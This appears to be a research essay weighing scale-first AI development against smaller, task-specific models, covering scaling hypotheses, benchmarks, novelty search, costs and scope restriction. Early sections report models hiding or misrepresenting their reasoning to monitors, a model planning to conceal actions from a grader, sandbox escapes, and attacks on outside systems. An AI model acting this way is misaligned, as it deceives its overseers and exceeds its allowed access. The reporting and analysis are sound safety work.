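OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October 2026. In September, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026) adds that on 18 November OpenAI named GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it was holding back because it needed more time.

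Developers want models to stay within their authorised scope, so these tests revealed a failure to meet an aim rather than an unexpected ability. Of the three cases, this one comes closest to what critics ask for, because a model did badly on a test and its developer acted on the result. But the press reports give no pass mark, so it is unclear whether OpenAI set a standard in advance or decided after seeing the results.

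In November, Mills reported on the debates inside both companies, citing more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with them. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful models. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The sources also said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it for the people who monitor them. Some published evidence supports this. In one training episode of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers found signs inside the model that it was working out how to hide certain actions from a grader, and none of this appeared in its written reasoning.

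The article is good evidence that such doubts exist, but not of how common they are, since worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. A public letter from July provides a firmer number. Infobae reports that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive. But the letter asked for the means to regulate the pace of development, not for an immediate slowdown, so signing it doesn't show that someone thought the unreleased models were too dangerous to release.

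### Bad method, good tests or careless security?

These cases became public because something went wrong or nearly did. Nobody has counted the large models whose new abilities caused no trouble, or the narrow systems that failed in similar ways, so the cases can't show how often scale-first development leads to harm. They are more useful for working out what would have prevented each problem.

Critics can see these late discoveries as a drawback of scale-first development, and Mythos Preview is their best example. Anthropic improved a general-purpose model, found that it could attack every major browser, and then decided who should have it. But a narrower purpose might not have prevented this. Anthropic could have promised only a model that repairs 80 per cent of the flaws in a given set of programs, but if Carlini and colleagues are right, such a model would probably also be good at attacking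 those programs. Deciding earlier which abilities to test for could have done more to improve the testing. A developer that lists exploit-writing among the abilities it fears can prepare a hard enough test before training and decide in advance which result would limit the release.

Anthropic and OpenAI deserve credit for finding problems before the public could use the models, and defenders can reply that this shows the tests worked. But models can be dangerous before release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Models that, according to Mills, OpenAI had not released attacked Hugging Face, and early versions of Mythos Preview caused damage while Anthropic's own staff were using them.

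Ordinary carelessness might also be to blame. According to Infobae, an internal OpenAI system used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September 2026. Anthropic's three breaches also happened in misconfigured tests. A statement of purpose would not have corrected those settings. There is also some evidence that careful security works. External testers found that an early version of Mythos Preview was very good at escaping sandboxes through known flaws and bad settings, but it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software.

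Carelessness explains how the models got out better than it explains the damage they did. A badly configured network is much less dangerous if the model inside it can't exploit the mistake. Engineers have to decide how much protection is enough based on what they think the model can do. If they judge by the previous model, as they may have to when the new one has just finished training, they can build a sandbox that is only strong enough for the old one.

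## What is the case for scaling first and exploring afterwards?

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack software. Defenders of scale-first development can accept this and reply that the same approach has produced much of what people value in language models. They draw on the history of AI, particular discoveries, experiments with search algorithms and the needs of safety research. All these arguments assume that scaling works, which can mean two different things.

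### Two scaling hypotheses

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis from a strong one. The weak hypothesis is that a model's error on unseen data falls as a power law in training compute, as Kaplan and colleagues found. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as the error falls.

Many researchers make an argument based on compression. A model cannot have memorised text it has never seen, so to predict that text well it must have learned something about the process that produced it. For instance, anyone predicting the next move in the record of a board game will do better by keeping track of the pieces. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite an experiment in which a language model built an internal representation of an Othello board that affected its choice of moves. They count this as progress,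 but say researchers have done little to test the rest of the argument.

The weak hypothesis is easy to test, because a larger model's loss either stays on the curve or doesn't. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call it uninteresting on its own, since a lower loss would matter little if it brought no new abilities. They argue that nobody can refute the strong hypothesis as it stands, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If a model with ten times the compute shows no new abilities, a believer can say that the next one will, or that nobody has tried the right test. They want researchers to preregister predictions that name exact abilities.

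This criticism applies to the strong hypothesis when it is used as a promise about the next model. It doesn't apply to the statement that GPT-3 could do things its smaller versions couldn't, which is an ordinary factual claim, or to a specific forecast about a named test, which can turn out to be wrong.

### The Bitter Lesson

The historical argument comes from the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he concludes from 70 years of AI that general methods that use a lot of computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin".

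Chess is his first example. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game's structure, and they were dismayed when a program that relied on massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning by playing against themselves. In a DARPA speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, entrants that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Computer-vision researchers once programmed systems to look for edges or cylinders, but they now use neural networks with very few built-in assumptions.

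Sutton sees a recurring pattern in which built-in knowledge helps at first and pleases the researcher, but progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who scaled up search or learning. He thinks the underlying cause is the falling price of computation. Researchers plan as if their computing power will stay the same, which would make human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. A few years later they have far more computing power, and the hand-built parts get in the way.

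All of this happened on set tasks, however. A chess program has to win under rules known beforehand, and a speech recogniser has to produce the right words. The history shows that researchers should not dictate how a system reaches a goal, but that is no reason to drop the goal. The speech example comes from a competition sponsored by DARPA, which later made common tasks its policy. The economist Brad DeLong (2025) raises a related doubt in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*. He accepts that compute plus general methods keeps winning but asks within what range of problems this holds.

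A defender can reply that Sutton's reasons for distrusting built-in knowledge also apply to lists of target abilities. Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and wants researchers to build in only methods that can discover that complexity. A developer who divides intelligence into ten abilities and trains for each is relying on a human theory of the mind, which may be no better than the old theories of vision. This is a fair argument against choosing every training task by hand, but a weak one against setting a fixed test, because a test doesn't specify how the system should pass it.

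The falling price of computation also explains only part of the growth in the compute developers use. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the compute used for the largest models had been growing tenfold each year. If the price of computation halves every two years, the same money buys about 1.4 times as much after one year, so the remaining factor of seven has to come mainly from bigger budgets. Sutton's case for preparing for cheaper computation doesn't justify buying computation before the price falls.

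It is also unclear whether he would count today's language models as a success for his view. His essay ends by asking for agents that can make discoveries as people do, rather than ones that contain what people have already discovered, and pretraining on human writing looks closer to the second. In late 2025 he gave a keynote at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, in which he expressed serious concerns about the current approach, according to Marcus's *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*.

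For a set task, the historical argument depends only on something like the weak hypothesis, with the task's score in place of the loss. A defender who applies the argument to a model with no set task must also assume the strong hypothesis.

### Did scaling stall?

Marcus had argued since 2022 that larger language models would never amount to general intelligence, because they would keep struggling with facts, reasoning, unusual cases and generalisation. By the end of 2025 he considered the matter settled and said that scaling had not worked, as he had predicted.

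Models have since improved quickly on two hard benchmarks, which is evidence against the view that progress would stall. One is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43, then solved the last problem that had defeated every model, and Epoch declared the test saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch had found errors affecting 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and these may explain some of the early failures. But even if two in five of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty, the early models still failed nearly all the sound ones.

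The other benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, tests generalisation to unfamiliar problems, one of the weaknesses Marcus had named. It puts a model into new interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best score rose from 0.5 per cent in March 2026 to 30 per cent in July and 62.7 per cent in September, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and earlier results from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. On ARC-AGI-1, an older set of abstract puzzles, several models now score about 98 per cent.

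These results don't show that scale alone was enough. On the day GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, it also scored 99.9 per cent with different surrounding software, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The size of the model can't explain that 37-point difference, because the same model got both scores. Reinforcement learning surely contributed too. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused this kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, so the company was using it to make them. Outsiders have little basis for judging how much model size, reinforcement learning and the surrounding software each contributed.

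Marcus's claim that scale alone would not be enough may therefore be right, even though reasoning and generalisation improved much faster than his essay suggested they would. He also conceded that scaling "may well be better than anything else we currently have". The record supports scaling without a stated objective less than its defenders might hope, because somebody has to choose the tasks for reinforcement learning, and both benchmarks existed before the models that did so well on them.

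### Learning from the prompt

The best example for the argument from discovery is in-context learning, the ability behind few-shot prompting. Before 2020, developers usually had to fine-tune a pretrained model on thousands or tens of thousands of labelled examples to make it do a new task. With in-context learning, a few examples in the prompt can replace them. For instance, if the prompt contains three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model translates the fourth.

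*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, tested how well the model could do tasks from instructions and examples in its prompt. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3 per cent right with only an instruction, 68.0 per cent with one example and 71.2 per cent with many. With many examples, it matched or beat the best fine-tuned models that also had to answer from memory. It could also use an invented word in a sentence after seeing it defined once. It did poorly on some tests of reading and of whether one statement follows from another. Adding examples often helped larger models more, which Brown and colleagues took as a possible sign that larger models learn better from a prompt.

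None of this was in the training objective. But in-context learning had already appeared in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which scored just 4 per cent on one question-answering test. Brown and colleagues reasoned that since loss falls smoothly with scale, in-context learning "might show similarly strong gains", and they trained GPT-3 to test that hypothesis. The usual story, in which OpenAI built a large model and was surprised, leaves out both the earlier result and the hypothesis.

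Critics can fairly use this example too. The team had said what it was looking for before it interpreted the results, and the only thing missing was a score at which the hypothesis would count as wrong. Defenders can answer that nobody would have had the hypothesis without first exploring a model trained for something else. On this view, researchers get ideas about each generation of models from the one before. Whether or not abilities really appear abruptly, Wei and colleagues similarly took emergence as a reason to ask if further scaling would bring more abilities, and they called the tasks that models could not yet do "prime candidates for future emergence". BIG-Bench contained dozens of tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance.

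The harder objection is that defenders remember mainly the useful discoveries. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* points out that the unforeseen abilities may include harmful ones, and Mythos Preview's exploits arose in the same kind of way as in-context learning. People could also have specified some of the useful abilities in advance. They had wanted machine translation for decades, and Google's researchers designed the Transformer for it. But people had not specified a single model that could pick up all these jobs from a prompt.

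The reply is that a team can want translation without knowing that a large text predictor will provide it. A team with a translation target in 2019 would sensibly have built a translation system, and might never have found out what else a text predictor could do. This seems right about the first discoveries, but it is a weaker defence of the next large run, because developers now know roughly what language models are useful for and could state many aims beforehand. To justify that run by what they may discover from it, they have to rely on the strong hypothesis as a prediction, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin say nobody can refute it in that form.

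### Exploration presented as confirmation

Exploratory research is a respectable part of science. In *Position*, Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue that machine learning needs more of it, and that reviewers tend to reject experiments that neither prove a theorem nor improve an application. They also argue that most experimental work in the field is already exploratory, although researchers present it as confirmatory.

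Typically, a team invents a method, tries many versions, keeps the best one and reports a statistical test showing that it beats its rivals. The team knows its own method better than the others and has often chosen the datasets. The test assumes that the team fixed the comparison beforehand, so trying out versions largely invalidates it. Herrmann and colleagues cite a study of programs that predict patients' survival, in which changing the datasets, the measure of success and the way of combining results could give any method, even a simple baseline, almost any rank.

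The same problem would affect a developer who trains a model, runs it on forty benchmarks and announces the improvements. Suppose the new model is no better than the old one, and each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of showing an improvement by luck. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one apparent improvement is 87 per cent. The developer could honestly report that improvement as an exploratory finding to look into, but would be wrong to report it as proof of a new ability. Readers could not spot the mistake unless they knew about the other thirty-nine benchmarks.

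Herrmann and colleagues recommend replications and neutral comparisons, in which researchers who know all the methods about equally well compare existing ones according to a plan fixed in advance. But they don't think machine learning is ready for strict confirmation as more mature sciences understand it. Results on one collection of datasets support conclusions about others only if researchers know what population the datasets represent, and they usually don't. Herrmann and colleagues prefer to speak of a continuum from exploration to confirmation. They describe a proposal from biostatistics for testing new methods in four phases, as drugs are tested, from a first idea to a good understanding of when the method fails.

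This position paper is about research on methods and says little about commercial models, but it suggests a reasonable compromise. A developer may train a large model without knowing what it will do, then treat the first test results as hypotheses. Confirming them requires fresh questions and a pass mark that the developer writes down before seeing the answers, but not a second training run. The compromise is less satisfactory for safety, because the model already exists by the time it is tested.

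### Robots in a maze

The arguments so far allow that a developer could have had an objective, but the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman think an ambitious objective can be a hindrance. Their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) gives the example of rock and roll, which grew out of jazz and blues although no jazz musician was aiming at it. The steps that lead to something new often don't resemble it, so people who keep only what looks like progress will discard them.

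Stanley illustrated this in slides for a 2014 workshop with a picture of a skull. People had arrived at it by repeatedly choosing computer-generated images that interested them for reasons unrelated to skulls. When a program tried to reach the same picture by favouring images that looked more like it, the results were terrible even after 30,000 generations. Stanley blamed the measure of progress, because the images that led to the skull did not look like skulls.

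*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested the idea on simulated robots in a maze. Each robot is controlled by a small neural network, using sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the goal. A program evolves these networks by testing a population of them, copying the ones that score best with random changes, and repeating. In the ordinary version, a robot scores higher the closer it ends up to the goal. This score is misleading in a maze where a dead end runs right up to the goal and the true route first leads away from it. The robots in the dead end score best, so their descendants stay there.

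Novelty search replaces that score with a measure of how unusual the robot's behaviour is:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ)

Here *x* is the place where the robot finishes, μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* nearest places where other robots have finished, and dist is the squared distance between two places. With *k* = 3, a robot that stops 1, 1 and 2 units from the nearest three scores 2, while one that stops 10, 11 and 12 units away scores about 122. The program keeps an archive of the most unusual finishing places, so a robot scores low if it finishes where earlier ones did. Once robots have filled a dead end, later robots have to finish somewhere else to score well.

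Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on two mazes, with up to 250,000 trials of individual robots per run. The third method in their comparison chose parents at random.

| Method | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random selection | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the ordinary method about 56,000. On the hard maze, aiming for the goal was no better than choosing at random. Novelty search still worked well when the researchers recorded 200 positions along each robot's path instead of only the last, which gave the robots many more ways to differ. But it mostly failed when they removed two of the outer walls, because robots could then find endless new places to stop outside the maze. It solved that version in only 5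 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for the ordinary method.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* extends the argument to machine learning in general, suggesting that the search for fixed objectives may limit what the field can achieve. It is doubtful that this supports scaling first, because scaling a language model isn't novelty search. Pretraining optimises one fixed objective, and building ever larger models to much the same recipe is hardly a search for variety. If the argument counts against any current practice, it is racing towards AGI through benchmark scores.

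The number of attempts, their cost and the damage they can do also matter. On the hard maze, novelty search needed about 35,000 trials in an average successful run, and a robot that drove into a wall did no damage. A developer can afford only a few of the largest training runs. Novelty search also rewards anything new, useful or not, so it would give a high score to an AI agent that found a new way out of its sandbox. The missing walls are relevant here because undirected search worked only when someone had limited where it could go.

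A defender can answer that exploration can happen outside the large runs. Researchers can try thousands of ideas on small models, and once a large model exists, millions of people can try it on different problems at little cost. This makes the analogy more plausible, though small models won't reveal abilities that only large ones have, and public exploration is a poor way to discover dangerous abilities. The argument still needs the strong hypothesis, since exploring a larger model is worthwhile only if it can do something the last one could not.

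But even with novelty search, Lehman and Stanley checked whether each robot had finished within five units of the goal. They used this check to decide when to stop and to determine which method had done better. The objective was used to judge the results but not to guide the search. Critics of scale-first development mostly ask for a test to judge results, so they could accept everything in the maze experiment.

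### Dangers that small models lack

The last argument is that some risks can be studied only in models that have them. Anthropic made this argument in 2023 to explain why a company worried about AI would build powerful models. It said that its most serious concerns might arise only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods, such as debate or having a model revise its answers according to written principles, work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how these methods change as models grow. If large models do turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from them. *The Checklist*, an essay about Anthropic's plans, likewise describes safety work that depends heavily on access to frontier technology.

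This argument depends on the strong hypothesis applying to dangers, so that large models pose dangers that small ones don't. If growth changed only the loss, researchers could do the work on small models. The events of 2026 give the hypothesis some support. Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview was working out how to hide actions from a grader, and researchers could hardly have learned what that looks like from a much weaker model.

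The same premise also makes the research hard to do safely, because nobody knows how strong a sandbox the new model needs. Anthropic acknowledged a related difficulty in 2023: safety research on large models might speed up the spread of dangerous technology. Critics say this happened. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses the company's leaders of letting early investors and staff believe that it would not push the frontier, and then doing so. This is one critic's account, but Anthropic itself wrote in 2023 that it had kept the first version of its model Claude for safety research and begun to release it only when other public models had nearly caught up.

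Anthropic answered that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. This is persuasive if other companies will build the dangerous models anyway. But every company in the race can say the same, and the argument then helps keep the race going.

Anthropic's position has since shifted. In 2023 it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of ability only if they met safety standards. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The June version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company expects rapid progress and must "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei,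 called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for the industry to coordinate its pace.

Of the four arguments, this one gives the least support to training a model first and finding out afterwards what it can do. A developer who builds a model to study a danger has a purpose and should be able to say what the danger is. For example, a developer who wants to know whether larger models get better at deceiving their monitors can choose the test before training, and can also decide which result would rule out letting staff use the model.

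## When is a smaller model built for a stated task enough?

Defenders of scale-first development argue mainly from what larger models can do, which leaves open whether a particular user needs it. For any one job, a larger model is worth its price if

extra accuracy × cost of a mistake > extra price per item

Suppose a large model reads 97 per cent of invoices correctly and a small one reads 95 per cent, and correcting a mistake takes $2 of a clerk's time. The large model is then worth up to 4 cents more per invoice. If a mistake costs $500, it is worth up to $10 more. Someone who has not named the job can't calculate this value, and so can't say whether the larger model is worth buying. A developer deciding whether to train a larger model has the same problem, and training costs much more than buying.

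### Two assumptions about scale

In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024) reject the assumptions that improvements in AI come from scale and that all interesting problems need large models.

Against the first, they plotted performance against memory use or running time on six benchmarks, from outlining organs in medical scans to understanding text, and found that performance gains tend to level off as models use more of either. Performance varied as much among models of similar size as between models of different sizes. For tables of business data, methods based on decision trees predict better than neural networks and run much faster. The paper also cites an extrapolation from 1,527 research papers, which estimated that reaching an error rate of 5 per cent on ImageNet, a photograph-recognition test, would take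 567 times more compute.

Against the second, they give examples of useful small systems. In one study of epilepsy patients, a simple statistical model predicted seizures as well as a deep network. A robot that can serve dishes uses an image network that has 11 million parameters and takes up 22 megabytes, whereas a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters needs more than 20 gigabytes.

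These examples refute the claim that all interesting problems need scale. The first assumption is harder to dismiss for language models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed how 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 scored on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Training compute explained only 32 per cent of the variation among all the models, but 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, where compute grew about 5,000-fold. Over the same period, the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold. A developer therefore needs scale to get the highest score, but can often reach a particular score with far less compute by waiting a year or two.

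### Energy, research and money

Varoquaux and colleagues estimate that the largest notable models doubled in size every 5.3 months between 2018 and 2024, while the price of memory hardly changed. They describe three kinds of consequence.

Varoquaux and colleagues calculate that within a few weeks of a chatbot's commercial release, answering users has taken more energy than training did. General-purpose models also use more energy per answer than models trained for one task, so the choice of model for routine work affects how much energy is used. But they also warn that efficiency gains can increase total use. This applies to small models too, since a model that needs a tenth of the energy per answer saves nothing if people ask it ten times as many questions.

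The push for scale also affects what researchers study. Reviewers ask for larger experiments, and success on a few benchmarks brings prizes and funding. Varoquaux and colleagues think this draws attention away from problems such as estimating a model's uncertainty, and from uses in health and education, where data may be scarce and a large model may do no better than a simple one.

Their third concern is who can take part. One of Nvidia's H100 chips cost up to $40,000, and training a large model could cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, so universities and start-ups depended on a few companies for computing power. Three cloud companies supplied two thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023, and the start-ups paid much of their capital back to cloud providers. Varoquaux and colleagues want researchers to report compute, energy and memory use, and to compare large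 systems with simpler ones. They also want reviewers to stop demanding experiments more expensive than those already done.

The benefits of a particular large model might outweigh these costs, but no one can make the comparison until the developer says what the benefits are.

### Small models overtake large ones

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argued against laws that use training compute to identify risky models, partly because newer compact models had overtaken much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent as many parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size.

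Hooker credits better data and training methods. She extended the argument in 2025 in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, where she expects future progress to come from sources such as compute used while answering, synthetic data and better interfaces. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, an investor's blog post about the essay, says she is either early to a great insight or about to be very publicly wrong. Mertens and colleagues' figures support her on the compute needed to reach a fixed score, but they give little reason to think that the best models could have done without the extra compute.

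In both of her pairs, the smaller model is also the newer one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of progress in methods. A small model also doesn't always mean a small training run. Epoch AI's *frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that developers who expect heavy use train smaller models on more text than the scaling laws recommend, because a smaller model costs less to run. Llama 3 70B took more training compute than Llama 2 70B, although the two are the same size.

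A comparison within one model family is more informative. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-4.7-Flash, which has 30 billion parameters, with GLM-4.7, which has 355 billion. Both were tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that each require the model to write a fix that passes the tests.

| Time an experienced engineer would need | Small model | Large model |
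|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 62% | 77% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 36% | 68% |
| Over an hour | 2% | 36% |

The best model they tested with fewer than 40 billion parameters solved 61.2 per cent of all the problems, whereas models of that size from mid-2024 had solved almost none. (The benchmark has faults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI found that many of the problems models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions.)

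Models can be much smaller for narrower jobs. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) covers relation extraction, which means identifying how two people or things in a text are connected. Fine-tuned models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters rivalled frontier models that had seen no examples of the task. The smallest takes about an eighth of a second per extraction on an ordinary computer processor.

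### Choosing a model to read contracts

The alternative to starting with the largest model has four steps:

1. State the task and the inputs it covers.
2. Set the accuracy that the job requires.
3. Test the smallest model that might be good enough, on examples it has not seen.
4. Move up to a larger model only if the small one fails.

*A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models extract 26 items from a contract, such as the parties, the governing law and the notice period. It compares Olava Extract, a model trained for this task, with five frontier models on 24 public contracts that lawyers had labelled. Precision is the share of a model's extracted answers that are right, recall is the share of the labelled items that it finds, and F1 combines the two in a single score.

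| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olava Extract | 81.2% | 87.4% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.3% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% | 86.2% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6% | 90.2% | 77.9% |

Olava Extract is enough for a legal department that requires 80 per cent precision and 85 per cent recall, and none of the frontier models meets that requirement. Another department may worry more about missing a clause and require 90 per cent recall. Olava Extract then fails and only GPT-5.4 passes, although it has the lowest F1 of all six models. Choosing by F1 would have given this department the wrong model, because F1 doesn't reflect its greater need for recall.

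Lincoln and colleagues ran the model on two graphics chips, each rented at $4.01 an hour. When they processed the contracts as a batch, extraction cost 78 to 97 per cent less than with the frontier models. The saving depends on volume, because a firm that kept both chips running all month would pay about $5,800 however few contracts arrived.

The accuracy result needs more caution. The researchers work for Onit, the company behind Olava Extract. They ran each model once on 24 contracts and calculated no confidence intervals, so Olava Extract's lead of 2.2 points over Gemini could be luck. They had also trained Olava Extract on almost 90,000 labels in the required format, while the frontier models got instructions but no worked examples. A buyer should at least add some examples to the prompt before deciding that the larger models are worse.

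Savings can also be too small to matter. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) puts the cost of 10,000 medical cases a year at $72 with a 7-billion-parameter model, $110 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $128 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and calls the difference material. The smaller model saves at most $56 a year, which might pay for an hour of its maintenance. At ten million cases a year, the saving would be up to $56,000.

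### Trying the small model first

A user can also apply steps 3 and 4 to each piece of work as it arrives. Zhou and colleagues simulated this using recorded runs of the two GLM models. Each software problem went first to the small model, and if that model failed or ran out of time, the large model started over. This used 16.4 per cent fewer GPU-hours than sending everything to the large model. The share of problems solved rose from 71.2 to 73.4 per cent, but the average time per problem doubled from about 42 to 84 minutes.

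The saving in GPU-hours is plausible, but the simulation could not have shown a loss of accuracy compared with the large model alone. It used the benchmark's own tests to decide when to switch to the large model, and it counted a problem as solved if either model solved it. A programmer with a new bug may have no such tests, so a wrong fix from the small model could be accepted, and the user would save money but lose accuracy.

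When no test is available, a system can use the small model's confidence to decide which cases to pass to a larger model. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a small fine-tuned model sorted written survey answers into topics and passed those with confidence below 0.5 to GPT-3.5. The combination reached an F1 of 97.5 per cent at 4.4 per cent of the cost of using GPT-3.5 for everything. GPT-3.5 is now old, and the method works only if the small model's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong.

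### Keeping a general model to its job

A company that needs a large model's command of language can still restrict the model to a stated task. This gives testers the defined scope that critics say general-purpose models lack. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) tests several ways of getting a model to answer requests within its task and refuse all others. One is to put an instruction in the system prompt, the text that a company places before every user's request. Another is to fine-tune the model on examples of off-topic requests followed by refusals. A third is to add a probe, a small separate classifier that reads the model's internal state and decides whether to accept the request. A fourth method, called circuit breakers, retrains the model so that off-topic requests produce very different internal states from those they produced before, which disrupts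 the model's usual answers.

In one experiment at IBM, a model with 7 billion parameters was supposed to do only mathematics and program execution:

| Method | Proper requests refused | Familiar off-topic requests refused | New kinds of off-topic request refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| Probe | 4% | 100% | 93% |
| Circuit breakers | 16% | 100% | 96% |

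"Familiar" requests belong to categories that the researchers used in training. With the system prompt, the model still answered about two thirds of off-topic requests. Fine-tuning worked almost perfectly on familiar categories but let through nearly half of the requests from new ones. In other experiments, fine-tuning did best with varied training examples of off-topic requests, while circuit breakers did better without that variety. Yunis and colleagues could also restrict a model to a task as narrow as summarising news, and most methods worked well with as few as 128 examples.

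A model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. Circuit breakers best resisted prompts designed to get round the restriction, but the experiments used small models, so they are weak evidence about restricting a model like Mythos Preview. Limiting a model's scope also saves little on running costs, because the company still has to run the full model for every request within that scope.

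### What small models owe to large ones

Defenders of scale can reply that compact models are often good because they were trained using larger ones. Epoch AI lists distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to match a larger one, as one reason small models do so well. Olava Extract was trained on labels produced by a frontier model, so its running costs leave out most of the expense of creating that model. If everyone had built only small models, some of them would be worse. This justifies having some large models, but not necessarily building an even larger one. If an existing model already labels contracts well enough, a small model built to read contracts would gain little from training on a better model's labels.

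A small model may also fail outside its stated task, or on the harder cases within it, as GLM-4.7-Flash did on the longest software problems. Olava Extract's test contracts all came from American public filings and were between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens long, so a firm that wants to use it on two-page leases would have to test it again. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) proposes using small models by default and keeping large ones for complex reasoning, safety-critical judgement and very long texts. This requires recognising these cases when they arrive, which a small model may fail to do.

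The four-step method is hardest to apply for users who can't list their tasks. Someone who pays for a chatbot may ask about a tax form today and a rash tomorrow. An office may have 200 different small jobs, each too rare to justify the work of choosing and testing a model. For these users, one general model is probably the better buy, even if a specialized model would do better at each job.

Software that handles open-ended requests may still perform specific tasks that a developer can list. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a paper by Nvidia researchers, argues that many of an agent's calls to a model are repetitive and narrow. A developer could start with a large model, record which calls recur, set an accuracy target for each, and test small models against those targets. The large model would still handle unforeseen requests, for which the developer would have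 no test prepared.

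## How could developers state objectives and tests before scaling?

A developer can use the repetitive calls in an agent's log to decide which tests to write. Before a model is trained there is no log, so the developer has to decide what the model is for and choose tests on that basis. Proposals for doing this range from asking for clearer language to demanding mathematical proof. They differ mainly in how much an outsider could later hold the developer to.

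### Specific goals, and more than one

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue against AGI as the field's main goal. They recommend that researchers describe their scientific, engineering and societal goals in highly specific language. They also want the field to pursue many goals by many routes and to spread its computing power more evenly among them. Finally, they want more people to help choose the goals, including users, experts from other disciplines, people affected by the research and the workers who label data.

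The argument for specific language is that when a goal is vague, the people building the system decide what the goal means, and everyone else may believe the system does something it doesn't. If a developer promises "better medical reasoning", a hospital may expect safe advice about doses when the developer meant higher scores on medical exams.

A developer with many goals can miss most of them and still announce a success, unless it said beforehand which ones mattered. The three recommendations also don't require anyone to record a goal by a certain date or name a result that would show failure, so a developer could accept them all and still choose its tests after training. Makers of narrow products, such as the contract-reading model Olava Extract, already follow one recommendation by stating a specific goal. The other two concern the whole field, so it is harder to say who follows them.

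### Declaring how to test a model

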